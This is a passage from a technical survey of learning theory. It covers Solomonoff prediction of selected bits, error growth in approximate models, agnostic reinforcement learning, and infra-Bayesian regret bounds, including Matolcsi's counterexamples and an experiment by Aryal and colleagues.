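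*Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) supplied a proof after experts had failed to answer the question for six years. It considers a computable rule that, given the bits so far, either predicts the next bit or abstains. If the rule makes infinitely many predictions about a sequence, all correct, then the predictor's probability for the correct bit on those occasions approaches one. The other bits can be anything, even uncomputable. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example in which the odd bits keep spelling out, in Morse code, a warning that the next even bit will be an exception. The theorem implies that these warnings eventually have little effect.

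The theorem requires normalization, the same rescaling that repaired joint AIXI's predictions in the copying world:

$$M_{\text{norm}}(b\mid x)=\frac{M(xb)}{M(x0)+M(x1)}.$$

If $M$ assigns 30% to the correct bit, 1% to the wrong bit and 69% to the record ending, normalization raises the probability of the correct bit to 97%. Lattimore and colleagues prove that there is a sequence in which every even bit repeats the bit before it, yet $M$'s unnormalized probability for the correct even bit does not converge to one. This surprised them because the other results they knew about Solomonoff's predictor do not depend on normalization.

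Their proof cuts off every program where its output first contradicts the rule. This turns every program that predicts a wrong bit into a program for a finite string, and the share of the total weight held by such programs shrinks to zero along any infinite sequence. For this last fact they relied on an unpublished result communicated privately by four mathematicians. Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find a public proof, but their own results imply it.

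Bauwens and Kuznetsov also studied how fast the predictor learns. If a 100-bit program generates the whole sequence, the errors (the probabilities given to wrong bits) sum to at most about 69, plus a small correction. If a program fixes only some of the bits, the errors on those bits still go to zero, but their sum can be infinite, even when every second bit just repeats the one before it. The sum of the squared errors is always finite, but the proven bound for a 100-bit program of this kind is about $10^{68}$, up to a constant factor, and nobody knows whether a much smaller one holds.

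If the chance of an exception on the $n$th occasion were $1/n$, it would go to zero, but the sum of these chances would be infinite, and the predictor would still be certain that an exception will happen eventually. Bauwens and Kuznetsov imagine someone who receives extra information from a black box every day. That person could come to expect that the sun will one day fail to rise, without ever thinking this likely to happen the next day. The box's output would have to be uncomputable, and no computable random process has any chance of producing it.

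The results for classification are more encouraging. A program that tells black-and-white films from colour ones can be short, even though a realistic distribution over films would be very complex. If a 100-bit program can do the sorting within a fixed time limit, the bound on the sum of squared errors falls from about $10^{68}$ to about $2 \times 10^9$, again leaving aside constants. For a predictor that takes the films as given and assigns probabilities only to the labels, the bound is about 69 plus a constant. But its designer has to know in advance which observations it should predict.

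### Rules that give only odds

Lattimore and colleagues left open whether the normalized predictor also learns noisy rules, such as one that makes each even-numbered bit a 1 with 70% probability. *Performance guarantees* conjectures that it does. In 2026 Kusum proved this for the version of Solomonoff's predictor that uses a reflective oracle, but the question remains open for the ordinary version.

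The proof starts from the predictor's own forecasts and corrects only those for the even bits, setting them to 70%. For the ordinary predictor, the corrected forecaster is outside the hypothesis class, because the predictor's forecasts are uncomputable. With a reflective oracle, the corrected forecaster is still in the class, so the predictor can do worse than it by only a limited number of bits.

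Kusum's result also covers rules that give a range, such as 60% to 80%. Let $d_t$ be the distance between the forecast at step $t$ and the permitted range, or zero if the forecast is inside it. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} d_t^2\Big]\le\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,\big(K(\text{rule})+C\big)$$

under every distribution that obeys the rule, where $C$ is a constant. This resembles Solomonoff's bound for realizable worlds, but the description length is that of the rule instead of the world. For a 100-bit rule, the total is at most about 35 plus a constant, however complicated everything else is.

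A rule of this kind is a credal set. Kusum's predictor learns it even though each of its hypotheses is a single distribution. Kosoy's warning therefore holds for Bayesians with a narrow hypothesis class, but not for every Bayesian.

### What an agent with finite hardware keeps

Limiting the running time of the programs does not make Solomonoff's predictor practical. According to *Learning with Simulators* (2026), an efficient algorithm can compute the time-bounded version's probabilities, roughly speaking, only if one-way functions do not exist. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) explains how to predict sequences efficiently, assuming that estimating time-bounded description lengths is feasible. Cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist, so a bounded agent should not expect to compete with every short, fast program.

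The agent keeps the bound of $\log_2 N$ bits for the forecasters it can run. It may lose the ability to learn a regular part of an irregular world, because a small class may lack the necessary recombinations, but its designer can add them. For example, the designer could combine 100 rules for the even bits with 100 for the odd bits and give all 10,000 pairings equal weight. The even bits then don't affect the weights of the odd-bit rules, or vice versa, so the agent only has to run the 200 rules. If one of the even-bit rules is always right and always certain, the agent's total surprise at the even bits is at most 6.6 bits. It will therefore favour the wrong even bit at most six times, whatever the odd bits are.

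This works because the designer knew to separate the even bits from the odd ones and included the right rule. A weather service that mixes a thousand false models will do about as well as the best of them. But if storms follow a pattern that none of the models can express, updating by Bayes' rule will not add one that can.

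## Acting on approximately correct models

The bounds for mixtures of false models cover only the observations an agent actually makes. An agent that chooses its actions also needs to know what would have happened if it had acted differently. Suppose a commuter has two models that both correctly predict that the motorway takes 40 minutes, but one predicts 30 minutes for the coast road and the other predicts 60. If the commuter always takes the motorway, both models will fit every observation, even though at least one is badly wrong about the coast road.

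If the commuter wrongly believes that the coast road takes 30 minutes, one trip will correct the mistake. But if it really takes 30 minutes and the commuter believes it takes 60, the commuter will never try it and so never find out. Many learning algorithms therefore favour actions that might turn out well, a principle called optimism in the face of uncertainty. This principle works only if the agent can recover from a bad trial.

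### How errors grow over a plan

In the best case, an approximate model's errors are small everywhere, including for actions the agent has never tried. Suppose that for every state and action, the model's probability for any set of next states is within $\varepsilon$ of the true probability. Suppose also that the agent earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each of $H$ steps and knows how its rewards depend on the state.

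Imagine running the world and the model side by side, from the same state and with the same policy. While they are in the same state, we can pair up their random outcomes so that they separate with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ per step. After $t$ steps, the probability that they have separated is at most $t\varepsilon$, so their expected rewards at that point differ by at most $t\varepsilon$. The error in the policy's total value is therefore at most

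$$0+\varepsilon+2\varepsilon+\dots+(H-1)\varepsilon=\frac{H(H-1)}{2}\,\varepsilon,$$

which grows roughly with the square of the horizon $H$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the error is at most 0.045 over 10 steps and 4.95 over 100 steps, where the highest possible reward is 100. The policy that looks best in the model can fall short of the truly best policy by at most twice this, because the model may overrate one and underrate the other. So an agent with this model could plan 100 steps ahead and lose at most 9.9 points out of 100, even though the model is false.

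However, the errors have to be small everywhere. Appel and Kosoy (2025) object in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that realistic approximations often fail outside particular regions. Planning can make this worse by selecting a plan whose predicted value is highest only because the model is wrong about it. If a navigation system has accurate times for 999 routes but lists a closed bridge as a 20-minute shortcut, it will send drivers to the bridge.

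### A good approximation that is hard to find

The horizon argument also assumes the agent already has the accurate model. *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) showed that an agent may need an enormous number of trials to find a good approximation, even if it knows one exists.

Their example is a maze that forks in two at every step. After 49 forks there are $2^{49}$ (about 560 trillion) final rooms, and one of them contains a prize worth 1. The agent has a complete map of the maze but doesn't know where the prize is. It also has a list of numbers, called features, for each room, and it knows that some weighted sum of these features predicts the value of every room to within 0.1.

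Such features are easy to make. If each room gets a random list of about 14,000 numbers, scaled to length 1, the lists for any two rooms will almost certainly be nearly perpendicular. The agent can then predict the final rooms' values by using the prize room's features as weights, which gives a weighted sum of 1 for the prize room and within 0.1 of zero for every other room. But the agent can choose these weights only if it already knows which room has the prize. Finding a room empty rules out that room and leaves the others equally likely, so the agent has to search half of the 560 trillion rooms on average.

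If a weighted sum of the features predicted the values exactly, the agent could solve for the weights after about 14,000 suitable observations. If the predictions can be off by up to 0.1, the features may give the agent no useful information. Du and colleagues point out that almost any choice of features makes the maze hard in this way. The maze is an extreme case because it has a single prize and no partial rewards.

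They also show that including the exact best policy in the class may not help. Even if a weighted sum of the features always picks the best action by a clear margin, finding the right weights can take a number of trials that grows exponentially with the horizon.

These results don't contradict the favourable one, because Du and colleagues allow a small error in each transition probability, and with trillions of possible next states, small errors can add up to a large one. They note that some algorithms need only a polynomial number of trials if the total error over all next states is small, as it is in the side-by-side argument.

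Later work located the threshold more precisely for an agent that makes a single choice among many actions. Suppose a model with $d$ features predicts the value of every action to within $\gamma$. According to *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025), finding an action whose value is within about $\sqrt{d}\,\gamma$ of the best takes a number of trials polynomial in $d$, but getting closer than that can take many more. With 100 features and an error of 0.01, the agent can get within about 0.1 of the best action's value in relatively few trials, ignoring constant factors.

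### Comparing policies instead of models

An agent might not need an accurate model. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the best policy may have a short description even if the world is very complex. For example, a driver can follow the rule "brake when the car in front brakes" without modeling any car's engine. The agent could then look for the best policy in some class without making assumptions about the world. Learning theorists call a performance guarantee agnostic when it needs no such assumptions, and the log-loss bound for a mixture of forecasters is one example.

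Agnostic guarantees are much harder to get for actions than for forecasts. An agent can score a thousand forecasters on one record of the weather, because the weather would have been the same whichever forecaster the agent followed. But a policy that chose different actions would have produced a different record. With two actions at each of 50 steps, there are $2^{50}$ possible sequences of actions, and each trial shows the result of only one.

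Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) showed in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* that an agent may need an infeasible number of trials even if a simulator lets it return to any state it has already visited and its policy class contains the best policy. They also found that a feasible number is enough when each observation can come from only one hidden state, if the agent also has a second kind of reset.

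Sherman, Koren and Mansour (2025) proved in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of First-Order Methods for Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can learn by gradual improvement if its policy class meets a certain condition. Roughly, the condition is that if no small change within the class improves a policy, that policy is almost as good as the best in the class. The maze violates this condition because a small change to a policy that misses the prize usually makes no difference.

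Other researchers keep the models and add a term for the models' errors to the regret bound. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) does this for an agent that makes a series of separate choices, and *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) does it for agents penalized for departing from a reference policy. If the error is zero, the second paper's bound gives the usual guarantee for realizable worlds. But an error that adds 0.01 to the regret each round adds 10,000 over a million rounds, while a typical regret bound for a realizable world grows with the square root of the number of rounds, which is 1,000 in this case. *Taming the Monster Every Context* also uses the largest error over all situations and actions, so Appel and Kosoy's objection applies to it too.

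### How accurate a capable agent's model must be

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) start with an agent that acts well and work backwards to how accurate a model its behaviour must contain.

Their agent pursues goals made up of as many as $n$ steps in sequence. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the highest chance any agent could have. Richens and colleagues give it either-or goals, in which it can succeed in one of two incompatible ways. Its choice reveals which way is more likely to work, and from enough of these choices they can estimate the probability $P$ that an action leads from one state to another. The error of the estimate $\hat P$ is at most

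$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Suppose the agent has at least 90% of the best possible chance of success on goals of 101 steps. The error for a transition with a probability of 50% is then at most about 7.5 percentage points. With goals of 10,001 steps, it is at most 0.75 points.

The bound is less informative for rare events. If the true probability is 0.1%, the bound for the agent with 101-step goals is about 0.47 percentage points, so the agent's behaviour could be consistent with the event being impossible or five times as likely as it really is. An agent can therefore be very capable and still have a poor model of rare accidents. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes can always act optimally without its behaviour revealing anything about these probabilities.

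The theorem requires only an approximately accurate model, which supports the view that agents can act well without an exactly true one. But it assumes a finite world with unchanging laws, where the agent observes everything and can reach every state from every other. These assumptions don't all hold for an embedded agent, which sees only part of its world and can break things it can't repair.

### Good inside the class and bad outside it

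One might hope that an agent that learns well in every world it considers will also do reasonably well elsewhere. David Matolcsi, in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, gives counterexamples. The simplest uses bandits, which are worlds where each observation depends only on the action just before it. (The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits".)

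Suppose the agent has a right action, with loss 0, and a wrong action, with loss 1. The observations are zeros and ones and don't affect the loss. The agent considers only bandit models. Its policy is to play the wrong action as long as the observations follow the pattern 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and to play the right action forever after the first departure from this pattern.

If the observations are fair coin flips, the pattern soon breaks. The expected total cost is

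$$1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\dots=2,$$

and no other bandit raises it above about 2.2. Over a long life, this is negligible, so the policy has low regret in every world that the agent considers. But in a world where zeros and ones simply alternate, it plays the wrong action forever.

Matolcsi calls this example somewhat contrived, since it's hard to see why anyone would end up with such a policy. A Bayesian who minimizes expected loss would not adopt it if they know that actions don't affect the observations and have at least one hypothesis that gives every finite record some probability. Playing the wrong action could then only increase their expected loss. The example still shows that low regret within a class isn't enough for a guarantee outside it.

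In his second example, even a Bayesian who minimizes expected loss does badly, but the example requires a strange prior. Some observations are pleasant and others unpleasant, and the agent thinks that its actions might affect which ones it gets, but they don't. The observations keep spelling out promises in Morse code that the agent will get a long run of pleasant observations if it plays the action with the higher loss until a certain turn. The agent complies, but the pleasant run doesn't follow. The observations then spell out an apology for the lie and another promise.

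The agent can continue to take the messages seriously even after many broken promises. Suppose it has one hypothesis on which the first promise is true, another on which the first is false and the second is true, and so on, with prior weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each broken promise refutes only one hypothesis, and the next one always has half the remaining weight, so the agent always gives the next promise a 50% chance of being true. In Matolcsi's version, the agent keeps complying for a substantial part of its expected life.

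A hypothesis in which every promise is false would solve the problem. If it started with a weight of one in a thousand, it would become the more likely explanation after about ten lies. The agent is fooled for so long only because its prior gives almost no weight to this obvious possibility. Matolcsi expects a Solomonoff-style prior to do better, since it also includes hypotheses in which the agent is rewarded for doing the opposite of the message's instructions. Solomonoff's normalized predictor learns to ignore such messages when it only has to predict, but Matolcsi is unsure whether an agent that acts on the predictions would too.

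### A predictor that chooses the question

Bob's losing bet against Omega, who chose which of two questions to ask him, doesn't require a strange prior. Suppose Bob says "yes" to both questions. Omega can then choose as follows, where each row has a probability of 1/4:

| Right answer to A | Right answer to B | Omega asks | Bob's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | A | wins $1.10 |
| yes | no | B | loses $1 |
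| no | yes | A | loses $1 |
| no | no | A | loses $1 |

An infra-Bayesian in Bob's place can use a credal set that fixes the probabilities of the right answers and leaves Omega's choice open. The table describes one member of that set. For any other fixed pair of answers, the set contains a similar member with the same expected loss. The worst case for betting is therefore Bob's average loss of 47.5 cents. Declining is worth zero in every case, so the agent declines.

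A Bayesian who modelled Omega properly would also decline. Suppose Bob gives probability $q$ to Omega choosing against him and otherwise thinks the choice is random, which makes the bet worth 5 cents. He should bet only if

$$0.05(1-q)-0.475q>0,$$

which means only if $q$ is below about 9.5%. Bob can also learn from his losses. If he starts with $q$ at 1% and loses 15 of his first 20 bets, $q$ rises to about 12% and he stops, $9.50 poorer.

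Bob has to compare whole policies when he makes this calculation. If he is asked question A and takes Omega's prediction of "yes" as fixed, then according to the table the right answer is "no" in two cases out of three. He would then switch to "no", but Omega would have predicted that as well. So his model has to make Omega's choice depend on the policy he adopts.

The infra-Bayesian's advantage is that it can decline without having thought of a hostile predictor in advance, but it also declines if Omega picks questions at random, and so gives up an average of 5 cents per bet. If Omega can't predict a private coin flip, neither agent needs to decline. Bob can let the coin decide his answer, which gives him an even chance of being right whichever question Omega asks, so the bet is worth 5 cents on average even in the worst case.

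### What infra-Bayesianism guarantees

Appel and Kosoy's paper contains the most general regret bounds for infra-Bayesian agents so far. In their theory, a model assigns a credal set to each action. A model is true if, in every round, the actual distribution of observations lies in the set for the chosen action. This distribution can change from round to round and depend on everything the agent has done, so the world may contain people who react to the agent.

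Suppose a delivery robot can use a corridor or a lift. One model says that the corridor gets a parcel there on time with a probability of at least 70%, and the lift with a probability of at least 40%, whatever the people in the building do. The best worst case is 70%. If $M$ is a true model, $T$ is the number of rounds and $r_t$ is the reward in round $t$, the robot's regret is

$$T\,\max_a\,\min_{\mu\in M(a)}\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[r]\;-\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big].$$

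If the regret per round goes to zero, the robot will eventually deliver at least about 70% of its parcels on time. It might deliver only that many, even though the lift would have delivered 95%. But if the robot's class also contains a true model on which the lift succeeds at least 90% of the time, the guarantee rises to 90%.

This still requires something in the agent's class to be exactly true, but "at least 70%" is much easier to satisfy than a complete description of the building. Regret in adversarial settings is usually measured against the best action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy chose a lower benchmark because that regret can grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

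Their learning algorithm has two parts. One is a prediction market, similar to the one in logical induction, with a bettor for each model. A bettor makes money if its model is true and the market's odds lie outside the range that the model allows. Another bettor makes money if the market overestimates the agent's rewards. The algorithm sets the odds so that the total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can keep making a profit, since it would end up with more than all the money, so the odds must come to agree with every true model. With 1,000 models, the market's total squared error relative to a true model is at most about 12, with 99% probability, however many rounds there are. (The measure of error is the Hellinger distance between distributions.)

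The other part chooses actions that either earn a high reward or help to distinguish the remaining models. How well this works depends on a number called the decision-estimation coefficient, which measures how much reward an agent might have to give up against models that it can't yet tell apart. Appel and Kosoy extend this number from ordinary models to credal sets. They show that, given a good enough estimator, it determines whether regret can grow no faster than $T^c$ for some $c < 1$. For learning in episodes with finitely many states and actions, their regret bound grows as $\sqrt T$, while the best earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$. Over a million episodes, and ignoring other factors, the bounds are 1,000 and 10,000.

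### The square-free sequence and the hot stove

Matolcsi finds that some flawed policies still have low regret by infra-Bayesian standards. He wrote before these bounds appeared, but his criticism applies however quickly an agent achieves low regret.

Suppose a bad observation gives a loss of 3 and the wrong action adds 1. The agent's hypotheses only limit the probability of a bad observation in each turn, which the agent's actions don't affect. The earlier policy plays the wrong action as long as good and bad observations alternate. If a hypothesis allows any probability, the worst case is a bad observation every turn, for a loss of 3 per turn. The alternating sequence gives an average loss of only 2.5 per turn, including the wrong action, so playing the wrong action there doesn't make the worst case worse. If a hypothesis allows a narrower range of probabilities, a long alternating sequence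 is very unlikely. The policy therefore has low regret under every hypothesis, but it still plays the wrong action forever in an alternating world.

A broader class would include the alternating sequence but still exclude some simple sequences. Matolcsi uses the example of the square-free numbers, which are not divisible by any square greater than 1. They begin 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 10 and make up about 61% of all whole numbers. Suppose the bad observations come at exactly the square-free turns. No hypothesis with finitely many states generates this sequence, so a conventional learner that considers only such hypotheses may play the wrong action whenever it sees the sequence and still have low regret.

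An infra-Bayesian learner can have the partial hypothesis about the sequence that no bad observation comes at a multiple of 4 or 9. This allows bad observations at up to two thirds of the turns, so a sensible policy loses at most 2 per turn on average. The hypothesis also allows the square-free sequence, on which the flawed policy would lose about 2.82 per turn, including the loss from the wrong action. The flawed policy's regret is about 0.82 per turn, so an agent that has learned this hypothesis can't have the flaw.

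This is an improvement because a partial description is enough to rule out the mistake, but it works only if the agent has a hypothesis that fits the sequence closely enough. Matolcsi calls the general guarantees "pretty weak", although he thinks the theory may bring researchers closer to answering the question. He doubts that anyone will find a class of hypotheses that is detailed enough to describe the world and small enough to fit inside an agent.

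His other objection is that the regret bound lets an agent waste good luck. Suppose an agent has learned that a hot stove burns its hand, and its hypotheses guarantee an average reward of 0.4 if it stays away. The weather then turns out better than the worst case, which adds 0.5 per round. The agent could touch the stove every round, losing 0.5 of reward each time, and still average 0.4. Its regret would be zero, which satisfies the bound.

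One proposed solution is to add hypotheses that limit how bad everything apart from the stove can be on average. Good weather would then raise the guaranteed reward, and the agent would count burning its hand as regret. Matolcsi asks over what period the agent should take the average. If good and bad spells keep getting longer, as in the doubling runs of heads and tails, a bad spell will eventually break any limit on the average over a fixed period.

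In the comments under Matolcsi's post, Kosoy replied that the agent would touch the stove only to explore, much as early chemists did things that looked foolish but led to useful discoveries. Matolcsi answered that his agent had already burned its hand many times, so this was no longer exploration. Kosoy conceded that the regret bound doesn't forbid touching the stove. But she said a natural algorithm would pick a plausible hypothesis and follow the best policy for it, so it would have no reason to touch the stove unless doing so was best under some plausible hypothesis.

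She also looked for a stronger requirement that would rule out the behaviour. She first proposed that the agent should converge to a policy that remains optimal when a little noise is added to the true hypothesis, but she withdrew this because several hypotheses can be true at once, and there may be no policy optimal for all of them. She tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior can never fully learn that the stove always burns, and may have to keep testing it occasionally.

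Kosoy's defence of natural algorithms is plausible, but it relies on how an algorithm works rather than on its regret bound. An agent could satisfy the bound and still waste any reward above the guaranteed level.

### Learning credal sets with limited computation

Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient, so an agent with finite hardware may be unable to use it. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes an algorithm that runs in polynomial time for a special case. The paper builds on *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024), which introduced bandits whose actions have credal sets.

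In the special case, each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the chosen action to the average outcome. For example, an equation might fix the average temperature for each heater setting and leave the humidity unconstrained. An adversary can choose any distribution of outcomes that satisfies the true equations. The possible actions form a ball, and so do the possible outcomes.

The learner keeps an ellipsoid of combinations of actions and average outcomes that it currently treats as possible. A simple version works like this:

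1. It picks the action whose worst case within the ellipsoid is best.
2. It repeats this action for a while and averages the outcomes.
3. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, it enlarges the ellipsoid to include it.

At first the ellipsoid leaves out many possible bad outcomes, so the learner is optimistic and tries actions that might turn out well. Each enlargement increases the volume by at least a constant factor, so the number of enlargements grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The learner never has to learn about outcomes that the adversary doesn't use. This version has regret of about $T^{2/3}$. With help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Kosoy and Pathak reduced the regret to about $\sqrt T$ by letting the learner stop repeating an action as soon as the outcomes look wrong.

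Small changes make the problem NP-hard, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (the shape formed by the possible probabilities of a finite list of outcomes) or letting the actions form a general polytope (a shape with flat faces). In either case, even an agent that knew the true hypothesis would have no fast general method for finding the best action, unless P equals NP. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example where the best action is easy to find once the agent knows the hypothesis, but the hypothesis is hard to learn. So although credal sets make it easier for a hypothesis to be true, they don't in general make it easier to learn or use.

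Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working infra-Bayesian learner of this kind, for small problems without changing states. In their main experiment, one of two actions pays off 70% of the time and the other 30%. In a risky world, the better-paying action also has a small chance of a catastrophe that costs 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent leaves open whether the world is risky, whereas the Bayesian agents give this a prior probability. The results for agents that always chose the action with the highest estimated value were:

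| Worlds | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, 99% prior on risk | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, 1% prior on risk | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% risky | infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% risky | Bayesian, 1% prior on risk | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian's, because it kept avoiding the more rewarding action. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that its regret still grows linearly with the number of rounds.

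The experiment doesn't test what happens when the true world is missing from the prior, since even the overconfident Bayesian gave the risky world a 1% chance. The regret figures imply that in the risky world, each use of the dangerous action has about a 1% chance of catastrophe. That is an average loss of 10 per use, while the action's advantage in ordinary reward is 0.4. A Bayesian who knew which action gave more ordinary reward would therefore avoid the dangerous one if the probability of a risky world were above about 4%.
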